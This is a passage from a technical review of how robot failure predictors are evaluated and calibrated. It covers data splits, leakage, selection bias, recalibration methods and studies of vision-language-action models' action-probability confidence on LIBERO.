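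*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) states the purpose of each set of rollouts. Its monitor estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images and the predicted effect of the robot's next actions. On LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, the study used 300 rollouts for training, 50 for validation, 50 for setting thresholds and 150 for evaluation. On a real robot that stacks plates, the corresponding numbers were 42, 22, 20 and 40. All of the threshold rollouts were successes. They are enough to measure how high the risk score rises during successful runs, but they can't be used to fit a map from risk scores to failure probabilities, because the best-fitting map would always predict 0.

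Separate sets are hard to collect when each rollout takes an operator's time. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives the usual size of a recalibration set as 20–50% of the training set and notes that so much data may not be available. An alternative is to leave out one rollout at a time, train on the rest and score the one left out. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this on a physical robot, where each fit had at most 11 failures of a stove task or 14 of a cup task to learn from. The researchers fixed the design of one monitor before fitting anything, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Fixing the design first matters because every rollout eventually serves as test data, so choosing a design after seeing the scores would have used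 all the test data for tuning.

### Turning a score into a probability

Researchers mostly use three recalibration methods, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives the standard definitions. Let z be the predictor's score on the log-odds scale, so that σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is its forecast before recalibration.

- Platt scaling replaces the forecast with σ(az + b). The number a stretches or compresses the scores and b moves them all up or down.
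- Temperature scaling uses σ(z/T), with a single number T.
- Isotonic regression replaces each forecast with the height of the isotonic reliability curve at that point.

Predictor B's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to z = −2.20 and z = 2.20. Platt scaling with a = 0.59 and b = −0.90 turns them into 0.1 and 0.6, the failure rates in the data, and lowers the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.120. Isotonic regression gives the same result. Temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged and adjusts forecasts above and below it symmetrically. Its best fit by log loss, T = 1.33, gives 0.16 and 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.134, so it improves the high forecast but worsens the low one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that temperature scaling was the simplest method and often the most effective. A failure predictor may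 still need the shift b, particularly if the robot fails more or less often than it did during training.

A recalibrated forecast always looks too good on the rollouts used to fit it. Suppose that a researcher replaces the forecast for a group of n rollouts with their observed failure rate, and that the true rate is η. The expected Brier score is then

η(1 − η)(1 − 1/n) on the same rollouts, and

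η(1 − η)(1 + 1/n) on new ones.

For the repaired B, with its two large groups, the difference is only about 0.007, but it is much larger with many small groups. Suppose every rollout fails with probability 0.3, and a researcher recalibrates an uninformative predictor on 50 rollouts in ten bins of five. Its Brier score will be about 0.168 on those rollouts and about 0.252 on new ones, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of 0.3.

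### Less visible ways to use evaluation data

Few researchers would train a predictor on their test set, but many decisions around the training can depend on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list tuning, feature selection, checks on when to stop training, and decisions by an analyst who sees intermediate results. In failure prediction, a researcher uses up evaluation rollouts by

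- stopping the training when the evaluation score is at its best;
- reading the policy's activations from whichever layer best separates failures from successes;
- rewording the prompt to a vision-language model until its answers fit the outcomes;
- picking the number of bins that gives the smallest ECE;
- reporting the forecasts made at the step where the AUROC peaks.

The choices of bin count and scoring step don't change the predictor, but they do make the reported number the best of several.

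Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe such choices openly in *SAFE*. They trained small networks to detect failure from a VLA's internal activations. On LIBERO-10, they set three tasks aside as unseen and split the rollouts from the other seven into 60% for training and 40% (140 rollouts) for what they call "eval-seen". For one network and one policy, their search grid has 72 combinations of activation type, averaging method, learning rate and regularization. They kept the combination with the highest AUROC on the 140 rollouts, reported the seen-task AUROC on the same rollouts, and used the successes among them to set the alarm threshold. The seen-task figures are therefore the best of many results, and the unseen tasks provide the cleaner test.

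The gap between AUROC on seen and unseen tasks doesn't measure the effect of selection, because new tasks are also a different problem. The network with the 72 combinations scored 0.930 on seen tasks and 0.845 on unseen ones, while another network, on the policy OpenVLA, scored 0.727 and 0.735. On a real robot, the second network fell from 0.868 to 0.642, even though Gu and colleagues had chosen the activations there in advance. The unseen tasks may also have influenced tuning. The paper averages its results over several random divisions of the tasks but lists one best setting for each policy and benchmark, so a task that was unseen in one division may have influenced the setting as a seen task in another.

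Splitting by frame causes the crudest leak. If we shuffle the 10,000 frames of 50 rollouts and hold out a fifth of them, nearly every held-out frame has a neighbour from the same rollout in the training set. A predictor that copies the label of the most similar training frame will score almost perfectly without having learned anything about failure. A practitioner interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described splitting data this way, pooling images from different vehicles and training on a random 70%. Another blamed constant re-splitting, which leaves no valid test data. According to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a review by Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage of various kinds in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines.

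The layout of robot data files makes it easy to let evaluation rollouts into tuning by mistake. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 3,118 labelled rollouts of seven policies on 12 real-robot tasks. One version of their data has three rows for each rollout, one per camera, so they warn users to split by rollout and not by row. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined data from a walking robot in which the column that should mark the end of an episode is always zero, so 352 of 9,961 training windows join the end of one episode to the start of the next. The audit found no measurable harm to the trained models, but such windows can still bring held-out rows into training.

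### What each kind of split can support

Splitting the data by whole rollouts prevents leakage between frames of the same rollout. How far the result extends beyond the study depends on what else the tuning and test sets have in common.

| Unit held out | Still shared with training | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The rollouts themselves | None about new rollouts |
| Rollout | Starting states, tasks, policy | New attempts from known starting states |
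| Starting state | Tasks, policy | New starting states in known tasks |
| Task | Policy, robot | New tasks for the same policy |
| Policy | Robot, usually tasks | Other policies on the same robot |

In simulation, splitting by rollout can be as bad as splitting by frame. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, two rollouts from the same starting state are identical, so a rollout in the test set may be a copy of one in the training set. The starting state is then the smallest unit that is safe to hold out.

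A split by starting state lets the predictor benefit from recognising the task. In the data of Selvaraj and colleagues, the failure rate ranges from 50% on one task, putting eye drops in a basket, to 100% on another, clipping a cable. If poorly finished attempts count as successes, a constant forecast of the overall failure rate has a Brier score of 0.195, and a forecast of each task's own rate has a score of 0.180. A predictor could achieve that 0.015 improvement using only the task instruction, with no information about the robot's behaviour. It would have no learned failure rate for a task left out of training. Selvaraj and colleagues recommend holding out a task or a policy to test for new kinds of failure. They also caution that the images may reveal which policy is running, partly because two camera problems affected every policy but one.

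In LIBERO, even new starting states may be very similar to old ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks repeat the training tasks with imperceptibly small changes in where the objects start. When they moved objects further or changed the tasks slightly, success rates fell from above 90% to nearly zero in many cases. Their results concern policies, not failure predictors, but a predicted failure probability of 0.1 that was accurate on the original tasks would get a Brier score of 0.81 on tasks where every rollout fails.

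### How much the best of many is overrated

Choosing the version with the lowest Brier score favours versions that were lucky on the validation rollouts. Suppose k versions are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. The best measured score is then too low by m × s on average, where m is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For 20 versions m is 1.87, so with a standard error of 0.02 the chosen version's score is about 0.037 too low on average, which is more than B's 0.022 advantage over the constant predictor.

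The bias is smaller when the versions' errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all versions, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and an individual part. The common part shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect which version ranks first, so the bias becomes m × s × √(1 − ρ).

| Versions compared | Independent errors | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
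|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

High correlations are likely in this field, because networks that read the same activations tend to be wrong about the same rollouts. The number of rollouts matters more than the number of versions. Going from 20 versions to 100 increases the bias by only a third, whereas going from 200 rollouts to 50 doubles the standard error for a predictor like B, from about 0.02 to about 0.04. With 50 rollouts, the best of 20 independent versions would look nearly 0.08 better than it is.

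Picking the top-scoring version is still reasonable, since the scores are the best available evidence about which version to use. That version's score is biased, but scoring it once on untouched rollouts removes the bias.

### CalVLA: eighteen models and a sealed test

Godwin asked whether the probabilities a VLA assigns to its own actions could predict failure. The policy was OpenVLA, which generates each action as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement. Confidence at each step is the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the seven tokens. Before any adaptation, this confidence was useless for predicting failure.

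The method trains the policy to be more confident in rollouts that succeed. Each training pair consists of one moment from a success and one from a failure on the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the way through the rollout. With confidences c⁺ and c⁻, the loss is

[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]².

A pair with confidences of 0.60 and 0.55 has a loss of 0.15² = 0.0225, and the loss is zero once the gap between them reaches 0.2. Because the loss depends only on this gap, raising both confidences by 0.1 leaves it unchanged, so nothing in the training moves the confidence towards the actual success rate. The training changes about 8 million added parameters and keeps the original weights fixed, but the added parameters also affect which actions the robot takes.

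The data came from LIBERO-10, with 50 prescribed starting states for each of its ten tasks. A rule that ignored the outcomes assigned 35 states per task to training, five to validation and ten to the test, or 350, 50 and 100 in total. Godwin trained 18 models, three for each of six strengths of a penalty that keeps the adapted policy close to the original. Among the strengths that met a minimum level of task success on the validation set, the selection rule chose the one with the highest average AUROC, or the weaker penalty if the difference was below 0.01. The average AUROC was 0.6301 with no penalty and 0.6297 with a strength of 15, so the rule chose no penalty. Godwin opened the test outcomes only after this selection, and only for the three models trained without a penalty.

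For comparison, Godwin trained three probes, which are small predictors that read the unadapted policy's internal activations without changing its behaviour. One is linear, one is a small network that uses a single step, and one is a network that averages over the last 25 steps. Each AUROC below is the average of the values at steps 130 and 260.

| Failure score | Validation, 50 states | Test, 100 states |
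|---|---|---|
| Adapted policy's confidence | 0.630 | 0.739 |
| Linear probe | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Single-step network | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| 25-step network | 0.738 | 0.621 |
| Unadapted policy's confidence | about 0.56 | 0.449 |

Every probe beat the adapted policy on the validation set but lost to it on the test set. The linear probe also went from last to first among the probes. Anyone relying only on the validation results would have recommended the 25-step network and dismissed the adaptation.

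### Selection or noise?

The other two rows of the table suggest that noise contributed more than selection to the drop in the probes' scores. The unadapted policy's confidence had no fitted parameters, and Godwin had chosen that baseline in advance, yet its score also fell by 0.11. The adapted policy was selected as the best of six penalty strengths, which should have inflated its validation score, but its score rose by 0.11 on the test set.

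With only fifty validation rollouts, sampling error is enough to produce changes this large. An AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07 on the validation set (27 failures and 23 successes) and about 0.06 on the test set (42 failures and 58 successes), so the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 0.09. These figures are rough, since each AUROC is an average of two, but none of the changes in the table, which range from 0.06 to 0.12, is surprising. The four scores based on the unadapted policy also share the same rollouts, so it is less remarkable that they all fell. Selection may have contributed to the drop in the probes' AUROCs, but five AUROCs are too few to show how much.

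The adapted policy's AUROC on the test set was 0.096 higher than the linear probe's, but the 95% interval runs from −0.011 to 0.202, so the test does not settle which is better. The intervals for its advantage over the two networks just exclude zero. Godwin had kept the linear probe as a required comparison because it was the simplest. If the study had dropped it for its weak validation score, the adapted policy would have appeared to beat every probe. The bootstrap behind these intervals resamples starting states within each task but does not resample training runs. The three runs had AUROCs of 0.710, 0.713 and 0.795, and a fourth might well fall outside that range.

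The adaptation may also have lowered the policy's success rate. The original policy completed 58 of the 100 test tasks, and the three adapted versions completed 58, 54 and 53. The average loss of three successes is too small to show that adaptation did harm, but on the validation set success had risen from 46% before adaptation to 57% after. The probes can't affect success because they don't change the policy. The adapted policy acts differently and therefore fails on different rollouts, so its AUROC and those of the probes measure the prediction of partly different outcomes.

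CalVLA tests only discrimination. It reports no Brier score or reliability curve, and Godwin lists calibration among the untested properties. The failure score is the negative of the average confidence so far, so it can't be read as a probability. Platt scaling on the 50 validation rollouts would have converted it into one, and its calibration could then have been measured on the 100 test rollouts.

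### When the base rate moves between splits

CalVLA's split shows how much the base rate can change unintentionally between training and test sets. Of the 350 training rollouts of the unadapted policy, 188 failed (0.537), compared with 42 of 100 in the test set (0.42). About one random split in 25 would produce a gap this large.

A constant forecast based on the training set therefore scores

0.42 × 0.58 + (0.537 − 0.42)² = 0.244 + 0.014 = 0.257

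on the test set. The drift costs 0.014, and the forecast ends up slightly worse than saying 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. A predictor with a Brier score of 0.25 would beat the constant taken from the training rollouts and lose to the constant taken from the test rollouts. Both comparisons appear reasonable, so a paper needs to state which one it makes. The training rate is what an operator would have had in advance. The test rate is a harder standard, since no forecaster could have known it.

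The same drift affects forecasts that do contain information. If failures and successes each keep their usual distribution of scores and only the base rate changes, from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

A drop in the failure rate from 0.537 to 0.42 multiplies the odds of failure by 0.62, so a forecast of 0.7 should become 0.59. Taking the new rate from the test set would mean recalibrating on the evaluation data, but an operator could estimate it from a separate batch of recent rollouts.

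Some studies set the failure rate by design. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real-robot task, and *EqC* (2026) uses 25 of each for a block-stacking robot. Balanced sets are efficient for measuring AUROC, but probabilities fitted on them reflect a 50% failure rate. If the true rate is 20%, correcting for it lowers a predicted failure probability of 0.8 to 0.5.

Balancing the outcomes across CalVLA's splits would have removed the drift, but only by looking at the test outcomes, and operators will face the same kind of drift in use. Balancing by known conditions is safer. *EqC* does this by drawing its 1,203 calibration rollouts from the original LIBERO and seven kinds of altered versions. This keeps the mix of conditions steady, although the failure rate within each condition still depends on the policy.

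### Is a shared benchmark still untouched?

Godwin sealed 100 starting states, but other teams had used LIBERO-10 for years. Gu and colleagues chose their activations by AUROC on rollouts from the same prescribed starting states with the same policy. Liu and colleagues then adopted those choices for several of the baselines in their own LIBERO-10 comparison. A researcher who adopts a published setting also inherits any tuning to the shared test data, even if their own split is perfectly clean.

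Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing a holdout set can badly overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Each example had 10,000 variables unrelated to its label. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but 50% on fresh data.

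Their remedy, called Thresholdout, answers the analyst's queries without giving direct access to the holdout data. For each query, it compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) stresses that the budget grows only with the square of that size. To keep a robot failure predictor's measured Brier score within 0.02 of its true value with 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 17 million rollouts, even for a single query. This bound is very conservative, and with looser settings Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the experiment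 with only 10,000 holdout examples. Robot test sets, however, often contain only 100 rollouts.

A common objection is that this kind of overfitting has proved small in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost a decade of heavy use. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the limited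 overfitting to similarity between models. This agrees with the effect of correlation in the table of biases above, because similar models make similar errors and picking the best of them therefore rewards luck less.

This is good evidence for image classification, but it only partly applies to failure forecasts. A set of 100 rollouts has ten times the standard error of the new ImageNet test set, which had 10,000 images, so tuning can exploit far more chance variation. The finding also concerns how the classifiers rank, whereas calibration depends on their actual accuracy. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new images, though it still ranked near the top. If its stated confidence had matched its accuracy on the old images and stayed the same on the new ones, it would have been overconfident by more than ten points.

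Newer policies seldom fail on LIBERO, which also makes it hard to test failure predictors there. *See What Matters* (2026) calls performance on the original tasks highly saturated. At a failure rate of 5%, a test set of 100 rollouts contains about five failures, too few for a useful reliability curve. Altered versions of the benchmark produce more failures. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 evaluation tasks, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports 93,800 rollouts of seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance. These versions will no longer be untouched once researchers start tuning on them, but researchers can easily create new tests by changing the objects' positions in a simulator. Gu and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, SimplerEnv, where they generated 100 random starting configurations for each task. A team that has finished tuning on LIBERO's prescribed states could do the same and score its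 predictor once on the new set.

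## Action probabilities as confidence: the first calibration study of vision-language-action models

Some policies already compute probabilities when they choose an action, so the failure forecast that takes the least extra computation is an average of those probabilities. Zollo and Zemel tested this in July 2025, in what they call the first calibration study of vision-language-action models (VLAs). They treated the average as a probability of success, not failure. A later version of their paper covers 22 combinations of policy and task suite. In all 22, the average has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the success rate would have had.

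### From seven tokens to one confidence

Most of the experiments use OpenVLA, which outputs seven tokens per step, one for each dimension of the action: three displacements, three rotations and a command to open or close the gripper. It divides the range of each dimension into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. For each dimension in turn, it scores every bin, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The robot executes the action given by the most probable bin in each dimension.

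Zollo and Zemel's confidence is the same average over the seven chosen tokens as in *CalVLA*:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)/7.

Suppose that the chosen bins have these probabilities:

| x | y | z | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The seven probabilities sum to 5.60, so the confidence, which is their mean, is 0.80. As a forecast, this means an 80% chance of completing the whole task, although the calculation uses only one movement. Other summaries are just as easy to compute. The product of the probabilities, 0.18, is the probability of the complete action, because OpenVLA computes each probability given the tokens it has already chosen. Their geometric mean, the seventh root of that product, is 0.78.

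There is no theory of which summary should match the success rate, so Zollo and Zemel compared four of them on four policies. The arithmetic mean had the best average Brier score, 0.141, followed by the geometric mean (0.144), the largest probability (0.148) and the smallest (0.228). The best summary varied by policy, though, and for UniVLA it was the largest probability. That summary barely works as a forecast, because on every policy its Brier score is within 0.002 of the failure rate, which is the score for predicting certain success every time. It did well on UniVLA because UniVLA completed about 96% of its tasks.

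*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), from the same month, uses other summaries of the token probabilities, such as the gap between the two highest and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is. These can distinguish cases with the same top probability. If two bins have a probability of 0.5 each, the gap is 0, but if one has 0.5 and the rest is spread thinly over many bins, the gap is nearly 0.5. All of these summaries describe only how concentrated the policy's choice is.

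### Twenty-two sets of rollouts

The first version of the study used OpenVLA models fine-tuned for three LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object and Goal). Zollo and Zemel ran each model at full precision and with its weights compressed to 8 bits and to 4 bits. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting states each, for a total of 500 rollouts. The later version adds LIBERO-10 and three more policies that output tokens (NORA, MolmoAct and UniVLA).

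Unless they were studying changes over time, Zollo and Zemel measured the policy's confidence before the robot's first movement, when the policy had received only the instruction and one set of observations. They scored it with two forms of ECE, the Brier score and log loss. The raw confidence has no parameters fitted to outcomes, so all 500 rollouts of a suite can serve as evaluation data. The table shows two of the policies at full precision. The last column is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate.

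| Policy and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.828 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.758 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.972 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA, Object | 0.962 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
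| UniVLA, Goal | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.932 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |

The constant predictor here uses the success rate of the same rollouts it is scored on, but estimating that rate from another 500 rollouts would raise its expected Brier score by at most about 0.001.

### Do better policies have better calibrated confidence?

In the nine original combinations, lower failure rates went with lower calibration error on all four measures, with a correlation of 0.95 between failure rate and ECE. Zollo and Zemel concluded that good task performance and reliable confidence do not conflict, which would mean researchers could improve the policy first and calibrate its confidence afterwards.

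The additional policies weaken this evidence. The correlation is 0.64 over all 22 combinations, but only 0.30 without OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. It is almost zero across UniVLA's four suites, and NORA has its highest ECE, 0.210, on the suite where it succeeds most often.

Both patterns would make sense if each policy's confidence hardly changed between suites. If a policy is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its success rate plus its ECE. For the ten OpenVLA combinations, this sum is between 0.87 and 0.94, while the success rate ranges from 0.53 to 0.88. OpenVLA therefore seems to have been about 90% confident on every suite, and its ECE fell as its success rate rose towards that level. UniVLA's success rate was already higher than its confidence. On Spatial it failed in only 2.8% of rollouts, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162, and the rest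 must come from underconfidence. If UniVLA improved further without becoming more confident, its ECE would rise.

Zollo and Zemel added a control that separates the average level of confidence from its variation between rollouts. They replaced every confidence c in a combination with the mean for that combination and scored the result. If S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the change in the Brier score is

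Brier(original) − Brier(mean) = Var(c) − 2 Cov(c, S).

The original confidences have a lower Brier score than a constant confidence equal to their mean only if the slope of success on confidence, Cov(c, S)/Var(c), is above 1/2. This means that a rollout with 0.1 more confidence than another must, on average, be more than 0.05 more likely to succeed. Zollo and Zemel found that the differences in Brier score were generally small, so the variation between rollouts contributed little in either direction. For example, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a constant confidence of 0.913 would have scored 0.249 + 0.381² = 0.394, and the actual confidences scored 0.398. Log loss showed larger differences in several combinations, which they link to highly confident failures.

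### Calibration during a rollout

To see how calibration changes during a task, Zollo and Zemel measured confidence at 100 points in each rollout, from 0% to 99% of its length, for the full and 8-bit versions of OpenVLA on three suites. In all six cases, both ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts also tended to be widest near the middle. They suggest that by then the policy has observed how the gripper and the objects interact, and they recommend letting the robot carry out a safe first part of the task before judging the policy's confidence.

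An operator can't apply this result directly, because nobody knows the length of a rollout until it ends. If a success takes 150 steps and a failure runs to a limit of 300, the halfway point is step 75 for the success and step 150 for the failure. The failing robot therefore has twice as long to show visible signs of failure. Evaluating every rollout at the same step would remove this difference, and the improvement might then be smaller.

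The published reliability curves compare confidence with success rate at 0%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the rollout. For OpenVLA on Spatial, many points are far from the diagonal at the start. Most are closer by 50% and stay closer until about 75%, after which calibration worsens. With the same bins as for the ECE, each point represents about 42 rollouts. If 35 of the 42 succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.69 to 0.92. OpenVLA's average overconfidence on this suite, roughly 0.09, would barely be detectable in a single bin, so the evidence for it comes from many points lying on the same side of the diagonal.

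The curves also explain why, when confidence was averaged over all the steps so far, its Brier score improved throughout the rollout while its ECE generally got worse. Averaging moved failed rollouts towards the low end of the ranking, but it also narrowed the range of confidences, so those at the low end were still far too high. Platt scaling could correct this by widening the range. A moving average over five steps improved the Brier score most in the middle of the rollout, though it didn't always improve the ECE.

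Zollo and Zemel illustrated how a monitor might use these readings when a robot puts a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper was within a few inches of an object. In one episode, the rule would have stopped the arm at 40% of the rollout, before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence was low at first but recovered before contact, and the robot succeeded. In a third, the rule would have interrupted a successful grasp. Zollo and Zemel set the threshold using all the trials of the task, including the ones shown, and present the examples only as a qualitative demonstration.

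### Averaging over reworded instructions

The confidence also depends on how the instruction is worded. Zollo and Zemel used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each instruction in 20 ways, for instance with "grasp" or "lift" in place of "pick up". They computed a confidence for each version from the same first image and averaged the 20 results. The robot still followed the original instruction, so the rollouts and their outcomes stayed the same.

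For OpenVLA, this prompt ensemble improved all four measures in all nine combinations. ECE fell by more than 20% on average and by up to 40%, while the Brier score and log loss fell by about 5–10%. These are the results at full precision:

| Suite | ECE, one prompt | ECE, 20 rewordings | Brier, one prompt | Brier, 20 rewordings | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
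| Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

On Object and Spatial, the remaining ECE is about what sampling error alone would produce. With 42 rollouts per bin, perfectly calibrated forecasts near the success rate would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on Object and 0.05 on Spatial. But the ensemble's Brier score is lower than the constant predictor's in only three of the twelve combinations with published results, and by at most 0.001. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble is useful, and this also applies to the 0.018 that Huang and colleagues later measured for it on Spatial.

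The gain was also much smaller for other policies. On Spatial, the ensemble lowered the ECE from 0.099 to 0.092 for NORA and from 0.162 to 0.157 for UniVLA, and raised it from 0.113 to 0.114 for MolmoAct.

Zollo and Zemel attribute the improvement to less noise in the confidence. Their test with 1, 5, 10 and 20 rewordings supports this. They chose the smaller sets at random, so the expected average confidence is the same for every size, but the calibration error generally fell as the sets grew. Part of the gain could still come from the rewording itself, since unfamiliar wording may lower OpenVLA's confidence in its actions and so correct some of the overconfidence even without averaging.

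Rewording the instruction also often changes the action. The six motion values exactly matched those for the original instruction in 13% of cases on Spatial, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal. The differences were usually small, averaging 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. Even so, much of the averaged confidence is for movements the robot never makes.

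### Scaling each action dimension separately

The confidence formula averages all seven dimensions with equal weight. Zollo and Zemel also used each dimension's top probability alone to forecast success, and the ECE differed by up to a factor of five between dimensions. No dimension was consistently the best or the worst.

Ordinary Platt scaling fits one pair of numbers, a and b, to the averaged confidence. Action-wise Platt scaling fits a separate pair for each dimension and then averages the seven transformed values, so it has 14 parameters instead of two. In a simplified case with two dimensions, x and yaw, the probability for x is 0.9 in half the rollouts, which succeed 90% of the time, and 0.5 in the other half, which succeed 50% of the time. The probability for yaw also switches between 0.9 and 0.5 but is unrelated to the outcome. Fitting Platt scaling to each dimension separately leaves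 x unchanged and sets yaw to the overall success rate of 0.7. The averaged confidence is then 0.8 or 0.6, depending only on x, and the Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.18.

In this example the ECE gets worse, rising from 0 to 0.1. The unscaled averages of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 happened to match the success rates, but the new values of 0.8 and 0.6 are too close to the middle. Averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't always give a calibrated result, and correcting this one would require a final round of Platt scaling on the average.

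Action-wise scaling lowered the ECE on the LIBERO rollouts. Zollo and Zemel randomly split each suite's 500 rollouts into 100 for fitting and 400 for evaluation, and repeated this 1,000 times. They computed the ECE with ten equal-count bins. On Spatial and Goal, action-wise scaling consistently had a lower ECE than Platt scaling and temperature scaling, in some cases by more than 20%.

Each split used separate rollouts for fitting and scoring, so the comparison is clean in that respect. Both parts contain the same ten tasks, so the result covers new starting states in known tasks. Repeating the split 1,000 times averages out the effect of any one random division, but there are still only 500 outcomes. The fitting sets were also small for 14 parameters, with about 17 failures each for the full-precision model on Spatial. Even a constant forecast equal to the success rate of the 100 fitting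 rollouts would have a low ECE, since it would differ from the success rate of the other 400 by only about 0.03 on average.

### Certainty about an action is not certainty about success

The main objection to all these methods is that an action probability measures how concentrated the policy's choice is. A policy may be unsure between two actions that both work, or sure of one that fails. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a minimal example of the first case, in which a robot chooses between actions a and a′ twice:

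1. At the first step, a′ earns a reward of 1 and a earns nothing.
2. At the second step, neither action earns anything.

A rollout succeeds if the total reward is at least 1. The demonstrator always chooses a′ first and then picks either action with equal probability, which is optimal because the second choice doesn't matter. A policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly succeeds on every rollout, but its confidence is 1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. As a forecast of success, the second-step confidence has a Brier score of 0.25, while the constant predictor scores 0. Averaging the confidence over both steps gives 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.0625, which is better but still worse than the constant predictor's.

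More training on demonstrations can't help, since the policy already matches the demonstrator exactly. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the gripper as a practical example. While the hand is empty and moving, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who recorded the demonstrations opened and closed it at random, the policy will split its probability between open and closed for reasons unrelated to the task.

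OpenVLA looks overconfident on LIBERO-10, with a confidence of about 0.91 and a success rate of 0.53. A policy can put most of its probability on one action because all the demonstrations used it, even if that action is wrong for the current scene.

The objection applies to raw probabilities. A function fitted to rollout outcomes could learn from the two-step example that a confidence of 0.5 at the second step is always followed by success, and would then forecast a success probability of 1. Fitting it to labels for the correct action at each step wouldn't be enough, because the policy's action probabilities are already correct. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that OpenVLA's probabilities became much better forecasts once they trained a small network on rollout outcomes. The Brier score on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks was 0.197, compared with 0.356 for a running average of the raw probabilities.

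### What token probabilities can still reveal

Two other studies also found information in token probabilities that a simple average loses. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, averaged the entropy of OpenVLA's tokens over whole rollouts and got an AUROC of 0.468 for failure on LIBERO-10, no better than guessing. They suggest that a failure may involve only a brief spike in entropy, which hundreds of ordinary steps dilute. They replaced the mean with the highest mean over any window of w consecutive steps, changed the weight of steps where a movement reverses direction, and gave each action dimension its own weight. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.838.

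They tuned these settings on half the rollouts of each suite and tested them on the other half. With the settings tuned on Spatial, the AUROC on LIBERO-10 was 0.715, so part of the gain carries over to different tasks and part depends on tuning to the suite. The step they call calibration chooses weights that maximise AUROC. It doesn't turn the score into a probability, and they report no Brier score or ECE.

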